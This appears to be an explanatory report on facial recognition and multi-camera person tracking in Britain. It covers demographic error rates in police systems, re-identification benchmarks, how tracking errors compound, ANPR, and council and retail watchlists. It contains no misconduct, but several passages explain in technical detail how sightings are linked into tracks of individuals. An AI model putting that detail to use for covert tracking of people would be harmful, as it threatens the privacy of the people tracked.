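| White | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% |

The false match rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test but cut the share of correct matches from 99.0% to 91.9%.

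In a retrospective search, a false match may make a suspect of the person whose custody photograph comes up. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for each demographic group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women make up 1% of arrests in the figures it used, but would be 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.7. White men make up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of those matches. The real shares could differ, because the test database held equal numbers of each group and the national one does not.

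The Home Office's *Summary* of the results said that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from this bias, and that the government had asked the police inspectorate to check. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, some acted on a match without enough further enquiry, and some searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

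### The Essex studies

Essex Police use a live system from another company, Corsight, and two studies of it produced very different results. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) replayed the 2022 video from London and Cardiff and found that the system identified 89% at the same threshold. It estimated one false alert per 5,700 passers-by for a watchlist of 18,000.

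Differences in cameras, positioning and photographs could explain much of this gap, but the published accounts do not show whether they do. For anyone hoping to locate people, the gap matters more than any of the differences between groups, because it is the difference between finding nearly everyone and missing half.

The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was better at identifying Black people and men. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) put the difference between Black people and other ethnic groups at 27%. This is the reverse of the problem people usually expect, but it is still unequal, because a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. The National Physical Laboratory found that 94% of Black men and 86% of white men were identified, but the difference was not statistically significant.

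Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force said that neither of the two studies had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is hard to reconcile with the passages of the Cambridge report quoted in Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Six cases are weak evidence, but they do point towards a difference.

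The laboratory's finding that the system was equitable at a threshold of 55 also rests on very few cases. Just three of its test subjects triggered all seven false alerts at that threshold. At 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups was significant. The estimated false alert rate for Black women at 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, was one in 375, well above the College of Policing's guideline of fewer than one in 1,000.

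Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, told the force that it should not normally go below 50 and advised against going above 55, because the system would then miss more offenders who were a danger to the public. Essex Police chose 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight later announced that the cameras had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate, about six false matches would be expected even with a list of only 1,800. As in London, the street record is better than the laboratory result. If the system is still missing half the people on its list, that could be part of the reason.

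### The replacement for the national system

In November 2026 the Home Office announced that police forces could start using a new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027, and described it as "highly accurate and without bias". The Home Office did not name the algorithm, but it is probably the one made by Idemia, which the government had already chosen for its new national matching service.

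The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no errors, and therefore no differences between demographic groups, at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale. In all 3,513 searches for people in the database, the right person came first with a score above the threshold, and searches for people who were not in it produced no false matches. Differences appeared outside that range. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

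This is clearly better than the Cognitec result on the same photographs, but those photographs were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. The high-definition camera filming a 20-metre street captures about six. The National Physical Laboratory warned that scores can shift with picture quality, so the police may need to adjust the threshold. A threshold that produces no errors on sharp photographs may therefore miss people, or match the wrong ones, when an investigator searches with a still from a shop camera.

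## How sightings on different cameras are joined into a track

Police were tracking people from camera to camera long before software could help. An officer starts from a confirmed sighting, works out which cameras the person could have passed next, gets the recordings and watches them until the person turns up again.

### Tracking by eye

After the riots of August 2011, the Met estimated that it had about 20,000 hours of CCTV to view and assigned 125 officers to the job for a weekend, according to ChiswickW4's *7.5 Million People Now Viewed Police Suspect Page* (2011). O'Mahony and Berkoff interviewed the detective in charge more than a year later for *Metropolitan Police makes huge advances in use of CCTV in investigations*. By then his team, which had 633 officers and staff at its peak, had collected over 200,000 hours of footage, and viewing it and preparing evidence from it had taken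 more time than any other task. Watching all of it at normal speed would have taken the original 125 officers 1,600 hours each, or about 40 weeks of full-time work. Much of the effort probably went into recognising people at a single scene rather than following them across London.

The investigation of the nerve-agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018 depended much more on tracking. The police did not know whom they were looking for, so they began with everyone who had been nearby. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Update 22 November* reports that in about three months the police viewed over 4,000 hours of footage and assessed 2,500 pedestrians and 14,000 vehicles. In a statement published by the United Nations (2018), the Prime Minister told the House of Commons that around 250 detectives had gone through more than 11,000 hours by September. According to The Independent,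 tracing two suspects through this footage led the police to the men's hotel in east London.

The head of counter-terrorism policing set out the resulting track in *ACSO Neil Basu* (Basu, 2018). On the day of the attack, cameras filmed the men leaving Salisbury station at 11.48, on Wilton Road at 11.58, in Fisherton Street at 13.05 and 13.08, back at the station at 13.50 and at Heathrow passport control at 19.28. The police also had footage of them near the Skripals' house. Even so, six months after the attack, Basu asked the public to help fill in the men's movements between 11.30 and 14.00 that day.

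### How software links the sightings

Automated tracking splits the work into similar steps. *Syn2RealTrack* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for following people and machines through warehouses. The system first finds each person in every frame and draws a box around them. It uses the person's speed to predict where the box should be in the next frame, then searches for a box that overlaps the prediction and looks similar. This gives a tracklet, a record of one person's movement through one camera's view.

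To compare tracklets from different cameras, the software needs a template of the whole body. Tran and colleagues' system locates the joints, divides the body into six regions and computes 512 numbers for each region. Developers train the network much as they would for faces. Clothing makes up most of what a camera records of a person, so the template largely describes what someone is wearing, even though developers don't have to program the network to use clothing.

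Cars, railings and other people often hide part of the body. The system therefore gives each region p a visibility v between 0 and 1 and compares two sightings, a and b, by

distance = Σ v(a,p) × v(b,p) × (1 − similarity(p)) / Σ v(a,p) × v(b,p)

where both sums run over the six regions. If a parked van hides the legs in one picture, their visibility is close to zero, and the comparison rests on the head, arms and torso.

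A tracking system can rule out many links between sightings by checking their locations and times before it compares appearance. Shrestha, Nakayama and Scott (2026), in *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries*, reject a link if the person would have had to move more than 2.5 metres plus 0.15 metres for every frame since the last sighting. At 30 frames a second, the per-frame allowance equals 4.5 metres a second, a fast run.

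On a high street the cameras are further apart, but the same reasoning works. Suppose the lamp post is 250 metres beyond the shop that the woman in the green coat passes at 9.14. At a normal walking pace she gets there three minutes later. A green coat seen at the lamp post 20 seconds after she passes the shop must belong to someone else, since nobody can run at 12.5 metres a second. If 30 people a minute pass the lamp post and the software considers everyone who arrives between two and five minutes after she passed the shop, it has about 90 candidates instead of the thousands who pass in a day. But if she stops for coffee, she arrives too late to be considered and the software loses her.

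The software can also learn the routes people or vehicles usually take. *TRACER* (2025) describes a search system that uses the whole route so far, not just the last camera, to predict which camera the target will pass next, and checks the most likely recordings first. Detectives do something similar when they guess that a suspect walking towards a station will catch a train.

The software then groups sightings that are close enough in appearance, place and time, which is called clustering. It can use simple rules to avoid obvious mistakes, such as never grouping two people who appear in the same frame. Each group gets an arbitrary label, such as "person 4,117". A face match on any one sighting attaches a name to the whole group, so if the software has mixed two people's sightings together, both people's movements are recorded under that name.

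### Three designs for a tracking system

A city could use these methods in several ways, which differ most in whose movements they record.

The most limited design is live facial recognition at many cameras, with a log of the alerts. It needs no body templates, and people not on the watchlist leave no record as long as the software deletes their face templates. A listed person's track has a gap wherever a camera misses them. In the 2022 test, this happened on about one pass in five at the Met's threshold.

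Another design stores a template of everyone who passes, with the place and time, so that investigators can search later. Starting with a picture from a crime scene, they can look for earlier and later sightings of the same person.

Storage would not be much of an obstacle. A template of six times 512 numbers takes up about 12 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Templates for the 35,000 people who walked past in a day during one of the Oxford Street tests would take up about 430 megabytes. A thousand cameras that busy would produce about 13 terabytes a month, which fits on one large hard disk. Computing the templates is also quick. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) processed 329 pictures of people a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, a single picture of each of those 35,000 people would take less than two minutes, not counting the computing needed to find the people in the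 video.

The most ambitious design tracks people live from camera to camera, keeping a current position and a label for everyone in view. Shrestha and colleagues did this for 16 warehouse cameras at about 31 frames a second on one graphics card, not counting the time to decode the pictures. The police would need this design to intercept someone who is not on a watchlist, or to follow a suspect without stopping them. Live tracking has to identify each person without the later footage that a search after the event can use to correct an earlier guess.

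### How researchers score re-identification and tracking

In a re-identification test, the software gets a picture of someone and ranks pictures from other cameras by how similar they are to it. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top picture shows the right person. *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (2025) defines a curve that gives the probability that the right identity appears among the first k results, and rank-1 accuracy is its value at k = 1.

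Finding one more picture of someone is not enough to reconstruct a journey, so researchers also report mean average precision (mAP). Suppose the collection has three pictures of the woman in the green coat, and the software ranks them first, fourth and tenth. The shares of correct pictures in the top one, top four and top ten are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10. The average of these, 60%, is the average precision of that search, and mAP is the mean over all searches. Under rank-1 accuracy, the same search is a complete success, even though two of the three pictures ranked fourth and tenth.

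For whole tracks the usual measure is IDF1, which *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes as sensitive to identity switches. It pairs each real person with at most one of the software's labels and then computes

IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

where IDTP counts the sightings with the right label, IDFP the labelled sightings that do not fit the pairing, and IDFN the real sightings that the pairing leaves out. If the software sees a person 100 times but changes their label after 60, only the first 60 count as right. The other 40 count once as false labels and once as missed sightings, so IDF1 is 120/200, or 60%.

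Competitions now often use higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) instead. At each level of strictness, HOTA is the square root of the product of detection accuracy, which measures how well the software finds people, and association accuracy, which measures how consistently it identifies each person.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Re-identification works very well when people stay in the same clothes and the software was trained on pictures from the same collection as the test pictures. The model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) had a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5% on Market-1501, a standard test, and 86.8% on the harder MSMT17.

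A change of clothes makes a large difference:

| Test set | Clothes | Rank-1 accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Ordinary test | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| PRCC | Same | 100% | 99.4% |
| PRCC | Changed | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| LTCC | Changed | 60.9% | 33.3% |
| DeepChange | Same or changed | 66.8% | 27.7% |

All the results except the first are from Nir and colleagues. PRCC has 221 people and three cameras, while DeepChange has 1,121 people and 17 outdoor surveillance cameras, according to *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026). On DeepChange the software ranked the right person first in two out of three searches, but the low mAP shows that many of that person's other pictures were far down the list. An investigator following someone from one day to the next would find some of their appearances but miss many others.

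Tracking is close to perfect when several cameras film the same small area and the software has each camera's exact position. *Attention-Aware Multi-View Pedestrian Tracking* (2025) reports an IDF1 of about 96% in these conditions. Scores are lower on MTMMC, a set of real indoor and outdoor footage from 16 cameras, only some of which have overlapping views. In *CoWeave* (2026), researchers from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and elsewhere compared their new tracker with four published ones on this set. The best of the four had an IDF1 of 72.9%, and the new one had 80.5%.

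The same researchers also scored each arrival, meaning each time a person appeared on one camera after appearing on another. The four published trackers assigned somebody else's identity to 5.9% to 8.3% of arrivals, compared with 2.5% for the new tracker. The new tracker identified 86.5% of arrivals correctly. In the remaining 11%, it missed the person, left their identity undecided or treated them as a new person.

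The AI City Challenge, an annual competition, runs the largest multi-camera tests. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its best HOTA scores as 81.2 in 2024 and 69.9 in 2025, and Shrestha and colleagues report that the leading score in August 2026 was 56.5. The scores fell because the organisers made the task harder each year. In 2024 teams only had to give people's positions on the floor. In 2025 they had to draw three-dimensional boxes around people, forklifts and robots, and in 2026 they had to do so without depth measurements and partly in real warehouses.

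Linking sightings to the right person is harder than detecting people. On its 2025 validation footage, the system in *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025) had a detection accuracy of 83 but an association accuracy of 58. The baseline had an association accuracy of 29, and almost all the improvement came from relying on the tracklets within each camera when linking sightings over time. Later footage also seems to help, since the two best systems of 2024 used it and the best live system came third, with a score of 67.7.

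Unfamiliar cameras cause further errors. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025) explains that a network trained on a few places tends to learn their backgrounds, brightness and camera styles along with the people. Nir and colleagues trained a new model for each test set, which raised rank-1 accuracy on three of them by an average of 33 points over a general-purpose image model. Some of that gain came from learning to compare people at all, but a council that bought an off-the-shelf tracker could not count on the rest. Tran and colleagues trained their system mainly on simulated warehouses and tested it partly on real ones. It scored 52.0 and came second in 2026. One difficulty was that the camera data supplied with the footage ignored lens distortion, which put people's feet in the wrong place on the floor plan.

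### Why a city is harder than a benchmark

The test networks are tiny. The largest real one in Wang and colleagues' comparison has 25 cameras. Their own collection has 1,799, but these are spread over 139 separate scenes, an average of 13 each, and nearly all the footage is simulated. London has roughly 13,000 cameras visible from the road, according to an estimate based on street photographs. More cameras record more passers-by, and so more people in similar coats.

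Gaps between cameras may matter even more than the number of cameras. Shrestha and colleagues' system, which came third in 2026, matches identities using only the last 29 frames, so someone whom no camera detects for about a second gets a new label when they reappear. That can work in a warehouse where the cameras cover most of the floor. But the woman in the green coat is out of sight for minutes at a time, so this system would label her as a different person at every camera.

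Some tests also give the software information it would not have in a city. Everyone counted as an arrival in the MTMMC test has already appeared on another camera, whereas many people who pass a street camera have just come out of a house or got off a bus. In suitable scenes, Tran and colleagues' system uses the exact number of people and machines present, which nobody would know for Oxford Street. The cameras in these tests are usually synchronised, and their positions and angles are known. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score on their benchmark is not evidence of "deployment readiness".

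The benchmark scores are averages over everyone in view, but the police usually want to follow one person. The task is easier than average if that person is wearing a bright green coat. An officer can also check each proposed link by eye, so software that offers ten candidates for the next sighting, with the right one usually among them, could save a great deal of viewing even if its first choice were often wrong. The benchmark results are a greater problem for a system that tracks everyone automatically, because no officer would check each link.

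### How errors build up along a journey

A track across eleven cameras has ten links. If each link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that the whole track is right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per link, it is about 90%.

| Each link right | Whole track right, 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
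| 86.5% | 48% | 23% | 5% |

The last row uses the share of arrivals that the new tracker in *CoWeave* recognised correctly. Most of its failures left a gap in the track rather than adding a stranger's movements. With a wrong-identity rate of 2.5% per link, 78% of ten-link tracks would contain no sightings of anyone else.

In practice, errors are not independent, because some people are easier to follow than others. Suppose half the people wear distinctive clothes and their links are right 99% of the time, while the other half wear dark suits and their links are right 91% of the time. The average is still 95%, but about 65% of ten-link tracks are now entirely right, with 90% right in the first group and 39% in the second.

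One mistake can also cause others. *CoWeave* describes two similarly dressed people in the MTMMC footage who walk together past three cameras. The second camera sees them from behind, side by side, and a tracker swaps their labels. It then stores the new pictures under the wrong identities, so at the third camera each person resembles the pictures stored for the other, and the labels stay swapped.

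The tracker in *CoWeave* can move a stored picture to another identity when later evidence supports the change. In a test that replayed 100 cases of pictures stored under the wrong identity, it restored the right identity in 75, and 69 were still right at the 30th later observation. With this ability switched off, it corrected none. The revisions introduced errors into two of 200 identities that were right to begin with.

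A face match partway along can repair a track in a similar way. Suppose a camera at the sixth of the eleven points gets a clear view of the woman's face and matches it correctly. Despite any earlier errors, the software then has only five links to get right before the last camera, so the chance that its final sighting shows her rises from 60% to 77%. If one of the first five links is wrong, the software can trace forwards from the start to find the sightings before the break, and backwards from the face match to find those after it. If it can tell where the break is, the chance that all eleven sightings are right rises from 60% to about 76%. A few face-matching cameras at stations or main junctions could therefore make a network of ordinary cameras much more useful for tracking. But a false face match would put an innocent person's name on someone else's journey.

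Developers can also reduce wrong links by accepting more gaps in tracks. *CoWeave* sets the penalty for a wrong identity at 1 and the penalty for leaving a person undecided at 0.35. For a person considered alone, its tracker therefore assigns an existing identity only if it estimates at least a 65% chance that the match is correct. Lowering the penalty for leaving a person undecided to 0.05 would raise that threshold to 95%, giving shorter tracks with fewer strangers in them.

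### Searching by description and tracking without faces

An investigator can start with a written description instead of a picture. Some software converts descriptions and pictures of people into the same kind of template, so that "a woman in a long green coat with a black rucksack" can be compared directly with everyone a camera has filmed. In *Human-centered Interactive Learning via MLLMs for Text-to-Image Person Re-identification* (2025), one such model put the right person first in 73% of searches on a standard test and in 60% to 63% on two others. Adding an interactive step that used a language model raised the first figure to 76% and the other two to between 64% and 65%. A witness's description would usually be vaguer than those in the tests, and on a busy day many people could fit it.

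*Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) combines tracking with search by written description. Its system takes a description, a camera and a time window, and returns the complete route, across all the cameras, of everything that matches. Only part of the route has to be on the camera named in the query. The tests used traffic footage, so the results do not show how well the system would work for pedestrians, who are harder to tell apart than vehicles and less confined to roads.

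Tracking can work even if no camera films a face. Nir and colleagues entered a 2026 competition in which all the cameras looked straight down from overhead. Their software put the right person first in 99.8% of searches with colour pictures and 97.2% with depth pictures, which record only how far each point is from the camera. People kept the same clothes on, and the setting was much more controlled than a street. The organisers called the task "privacy-preserving" re-identification. It preserves privacy in the sense that the pictures show no faces, but the software could still tell people apart.

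A rule that applied only to facial recognition would therefore not cover much of the tracking. It would cover the lamp-post camera that matches the woman's face, but not software that finds her green coat on the other three cameras, an officer's typed search for everyone wearing a green coat, or the jacket search in the Home Office consultation.

Such a rule would still make it harder to put a name to a track, which would protect someone who only walks down a high street and disappears into a crowd. It would protect people much less when their tracks lead somewhere that records names. In Salisbury, the footage led to a hotel and an airport, and most people's daily tracks end at home, where the address can identify them.

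## Who would have to connect what

Software that links one camera's pictures to another's is useful only to someone who has both sets of pictures. The four cameras that film the woman in the green coat probably have four owners, with separate recorders and separate rules about who may watch. Somebody would need eight things to turn cameras like these into a tracking system. Britain already has all eight for vehicles and most of them for faces, but the ones for faces are seldom held by the same organisation.

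| What it takes | For number plates | For faces in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable cameras | About 14,000 sets | A few hundred council cameras, shop cameras, police vans and lamp posts |
| Links between owners | National | Mostly within one council or one company's customers |
| A shared store of sightings | One national database | No national store |
| A reference database of names | The vehicle register | Mainly custody photographs |
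| Retention long enough to search | 12 months | About a month for most video |
| Staff | Trained users in 74 organisations | Control rooms, and officers at deployments |
| Money | In place | Local schemes of £300,000 to £3.2 million |
| Legal authority | General law and national standards | General law, with a police law proposed |

### Number plates, the system that already exists

A police ANPR camera reads the plate of every vehicle that passes and sends it, with the place and time, to a national database. The Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) require a location accurate to within 10 metres and a clock check at least every ten minutes. When a vehicle on a police list passes a fixed camera, an alert should normally follow within four seconds.

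The database keeps the plate reads of all vehicles for 12 months, including vehicles the police had no interest in at the time. Each read records a place and time, so a search for one plate traces the vehicle's movements past the cameras. The Met's live facial recognition, by contrast, keeps no templates of people who are not on the watchlist.

The network grew largely by joining up cameras that already existed. Nine police forces began a trial in September 2002, and 23 took part in the next phase. By 2010 all but two forces in England and Wales were sending number-plate reads to the national database, some from converted council CCTV cameras, according to The Register's *Police have more than 10,000 ANPR cameras* (2010).

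| Date | Cameras | Reads a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10,502 | 10 to 14 million |
| 2021 | About 12,700 | About 60 million |
| January 2025 | Over 18,000 | Over 90 million |
| March 2026 | 12,076 sets and 1,878 mobile cameras | Over 100 million |

The 2021 figures come from a Home Office assessment of the system's privacy risks. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from two later versions, *National ANPR Service (NAS) and National ANPR Strategic Platform (NASP)* (2025) and *National ANPR Service* (2025). The apparent fall in cameras since 2025 probably reflects a switch from counting cameras to counting sets, which can each contain several cameras. Reads are a better guide to growth, and they have increased at least sevenfold since 2010. Britain has a little over 40 million licensed vehicles, so the average vehicle is now recorded more than twice a day, or nearly 900 times a year. If the woman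 in the green coat drove past one of these cameras on her way to the clinic each Tuesday, the database would contain a year of those trips.

It would not show who was driving, and criminals sometimes copy another car's plates. The national database also doesn't include every camera that reads plates. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2026) separately counts the cameras that councils use to enforce traffic rules, and Comparitech found 650 plate-reading cameras at Bradford council alone. Investigators have to ask councils and private companies for data outside the national system, according to the College of Policing. But under the standards, a council or company can also share a camera with the police, and both then keep their own databases of the same reads.

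### Who may search the plates, and why the list keeps growing

How far back staff can search depends on the offence. For "priority and volume" investigations, which include burglary, antisocial behaviour and unpaid vehicle tax, any authorised member of staff can search the last 90 days without asking a superior. To search further back, they need an inspector's written authority and a reason, such as new evidence. For serious offences such as rape and drug trafficking, and for murder and terrorism, authorised staff can search the whole year. They have to give a reason for every search, and the system logs it.

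The standards list 74 organisations with access, about 20 of which are not police forces. Eight have joined since November 2021, including the Pensions Regulator, the Serious Fraud Office and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency. Four of the eight joined in 2026: the Financial Conduct Authority, the prison and probation service, the Home Office's Border Security Command and the Insolvency Service.

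The ANPR trials of 2002 to 2004 already covered untaxed and unregistered cars, so the national system did not develop quite as Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch described. He told Liberty Investigates, in remarks quoted by Comparitech, that the police brought in ANPR against terrorism and now use it to enforce driving laws. The clearer change is in who may search the system. An organisation qualifies if it investigates or prosecutes crime and the police lead for ANPR accepts that its access is necessary and proportionate. Financial and pensions regulators also investigate crime, so more organisations could gain access without any change to the system's basic purpose.

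The database now keeps number-plate reads for one year, down from two in its early years. In *National ANPR Service*, the police describe the network as "possibly the largest vehicle surveillance system of its type in the world" and acknowledge that data on this scale could be used to track individuals.

The use of face watchlists could widen in a similar way, with the same cameras and software but different people on the list. In November 2026 the Home Office was considering live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events to find immigration offenders, possibly including people who had overstayed their visas, according to Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026).

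### Council cameras that match faces

The Liberty Investigates report on North Tyneside and Preston came out on 29 August 2026. It also named two councils that planned to introduce face matching.

North Tyneside has gone furthest, adding people to the watchlists on its 193 cameras at the request of Northumbria Police. Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, and others are in town centres. According to a document that Liberty Investigates obtained, the purposes are to detect crime, search for vulnerable people and "track suspicious persons and activity".

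The police can also ask North Tyneside Council for footage without knowing when something happened, because the council's system can search by a description of a person or vehicle. So the council has suitable cameras, a network that joins them and a way to search the recordings. When it announced the system in March, it did not mention facial recognition, but it presented live face-blurring as a safeguard. Blurring limits what an operator sees but doesn't necessarily stop the software from matching faces, and the Met's system does both.

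The watchlists cover only people the council added, and the cameras are all within the borough. If the council keeps the alerts, they could still form a record of where someone on the list went when that person passes several of the 193 cameras.

Preston's one watchlist camera is inside a council contact centre, where it checks for people banned from the town hall. The other 129 cameras with facial recognition switched on have no watchlist. Software of this kind often lets an operator pick a face in one recording and search for it in others without a watchlist. There is no public evidence that Preston uses it to follow people through the city. Lancashire Police can watch the council's live feeds during an investigation.

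All of Preston's face-matching cameras run on one platform, supplied by the American company Verkada. This makes footage easier to share, but it also makes a single break-in more serious. In 2021, according to Comparitech, attackers got into the live feeds of more than 150,000 Verkada cameras in the United States, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics.

Hammersmith and Fulham, in west London, has the most ambitious plan. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *New CCTV technology to help Met Police fight crime* (2025) sets out 20 live facial recognition cameras at 10 busy places, plus upgrades to 500 existing cameras so that software can follow suspects across the borough. The BBC's *Council to introduce facial recognition CCTV* names two of the places, outside Shepherd's Bush Market and the Westfield shopping centre. The upgrade would also allow retrospective face searches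 across the network, according to Biometric Update. The plan would combine matching and re-identification in one control room, which no British council is known to have done. In August 2026, eleven months after the announcement, the council told Liberty Investigates that the live cameras were not yet working but that it had not dropped the project. The plan depends on support from the Met.

Harlow Council in Essex plans to join cameras, number-plate recognition, facial recognition, alarms and door-entry systems on one platform. It is spending nearly £500,000, of which £200,000 comes from the county's police, fire and crime commissioner. The council hoped to have the platform running for its town show at the end of August. Its plan describes facial recognition as support for investigations, which suggests it would be used more for searches after an event than for live alerts. Combining facial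 and number-plate recognition would still let an operator follow someone who gets out of a car and walks away.

Other councils have decided against the technology. Carmarthenshire County Council's *Corporate CCTV Policy* (2026) does not permit facial recognition or AI analysis of its video. In 2023 the manager of South Tyneside's CCTV called facial recognition very expensive and doubted that it was proportionate, according to Hello Rayo's *‘No plan’ for facial recognition technology in South Shields*. Less than three years later, neighbouring North Tyneside got its new system for less than the cost of replacing its old one. *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026) reports that councils in England are asking for more regulation as their use of the technology grows.

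### Links that cross a boundary

Tracking someone across a city requires following them from one owner's cameras to another's. Some councils already share control rooms. Hammersmith and Fulham watches 100 cameras in Westminster and earns money by providing CCTV services to other boroughs. Colchester has linked its monitoring with neighbouring Tendring's so operators can respond to incidents across the district boundary, according to Colchester City Council's *Stronger CCTV network to support safety across Colchester and Tendring*. These arrangements let one team of operators follow someone by eye, and the same links could later carry pictures to tracking software.

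Householders' cameras are also starting to be linked. Ring Neighbours, an app on which owners of Amazon's doorbell cameras share what they have seen, reached Britain in 2026. Sampson (2026), in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, suggests that community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance. Clips that people choose to post give police far less than a live feed from every doorbell would, but they can save detectives many door-to-door enquiries.

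Number plates are also easier to match across systems than faces, because a read is a short piece of text that every police system records in the same format. Face templates from different companies are generally not comparable, so a shared system would have to use one company's software throughout or collect the pictures and compute new templates. Either is possible, but somebody would have to insist on it, as the Home Office insisted on a common format for plates.

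### Shops that share watchlists

Retailers already have face watchlists that work in more than one shop. Facewatch, which supplies live facial recognition to shops, lets a retailer report a suspected thief and can alert other subscribing shops when the same person walks in. According to Biometric Update, it sent its customers nearly 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026, or about 1,650 a day.

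Each correct alert places someone on the list in a particular shop at a particular time. If the company keeps its alerts, it can trace that person's visits to several subscribing shops. The track may have no name attached, since a shop can report a face without knowing whose it is. Shoppers who are not on the list do not trigger alerts, so a log of alerts would not show where they went.

Facewatch is now connecting this network to the police. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the police would get an alert about four seconds after a flagged shopper entered. The alerts are for people the system classes as serious offenders, according to SecurityBrief UK, and the same platform handles incident reports and evidence for the police. The company was rolling out the platform by 23 November, according to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance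 firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026). The campaign group objects that the police can receive someone's photograph without that person knowing.

The police do not necessarily send anything back. North Yorkshire Police's plans for live facial recognition rule out sharing data with private companies or their face-matching systems, according to the York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority. If shops send information to the police but get none back, officers can learn that a suspect is in a particular shop, but the shops cannot search for everyone the police want.

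Tesco will instead use retrospective facial recognition in over 3,000 shops, together with Auror, a platform on which retailers record crimes and suspects, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Staff can search for a suspect's face after a visit, but nobody gets an alert when the suspect walks in. A search limited to one shop would show when the person had been there before, while a search across all the shops would show which towns they had been to.

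Petrol stations can connect a face to a vehicle. McConvey (2026), in *Facewatch, Forecourt Eye partner to tackle petrol theft at UK pumps*, reports that Facewatch and Forecourt Eye, a company that deals with fuel theft, are combining facial recognition with number-plate cameras. The police can look up a car's registered keeper, so they may quickly get a likely name for an unknown person at a pump. They could then search the national database for the car's other journeys.

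### The databases that supply names

Police watchlists generally use custody photographs, as Statewatch notes, and so do most retrospective searches. Recent estimates of the number of custody photographs on the Police National Database range from about 16 million to 20 million, but many people appear more than once. In 2012 the High Court ruled against the Met's policy of keeping photographs of people who were never convicted. A government review in 2017 let these people ask for deletion but did not make it automatic, so a search can still return someone who has never been convicted of anything.

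Passport photographs would cover far more of the population than police photographs, because most people have never been arrested. The police can already ask the Home Office to search passport photographs, but they have rarely done so. Figures that campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests show two face searches of the passport database in 2020 and 417 in 2023. The Police National Database, by comparison, handles more than 25,000 searches a month.

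When Parliament was debating wider police access to driver records in 2025, ministers said that the police did not run face searches on driving-licence photographs and that the change would not allow them to. The licensing agency already holds the photographs in a standard format, with names and addresses attached, so this limit is a matter of permission.

Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* warns that the government's planned digital identity scheme could create another database linking faces to most of the population. That would depend on whether the scheme stored photographs centrally and whether the police could search them. Searching a database of that size would produce more false matches.

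### Retention, staff, money and authority

The police keep face data for much shorter periods than number plates. North Yorkshire plans to follow rules much like the Met's, deleting alerts within 24 hours, most video within 31 days and, according to The Stray Ferret, the watchlist at the end of each deployment. If a crime comes to light six weeks later, the plate database still shows which cars were nearby, but the police have deleted most of the video that could show who walked past.

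A year of body templates from a thousand busy cameras would fit on about a dozen large hard disks, so storage is not the reason. Video would take much more space, but a tracking system could keep just the templates and a few pictures of each person.

Staffing limits live tracking more than it limits searches after the event. Staffing one control-room seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, the work of four or five people before allowing for holidays and sickness. Officers then have to reach the suspect. The Met switches on its fixed cameras only when it has officers nearby, so running them all day across London would take far more officers than it now uses. A retrospective search can wait until a detective has time, and software that finds a green coat in seconds saves many hours of viewing. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, plans more AI analysis of CCTV despite a tight budget,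 according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

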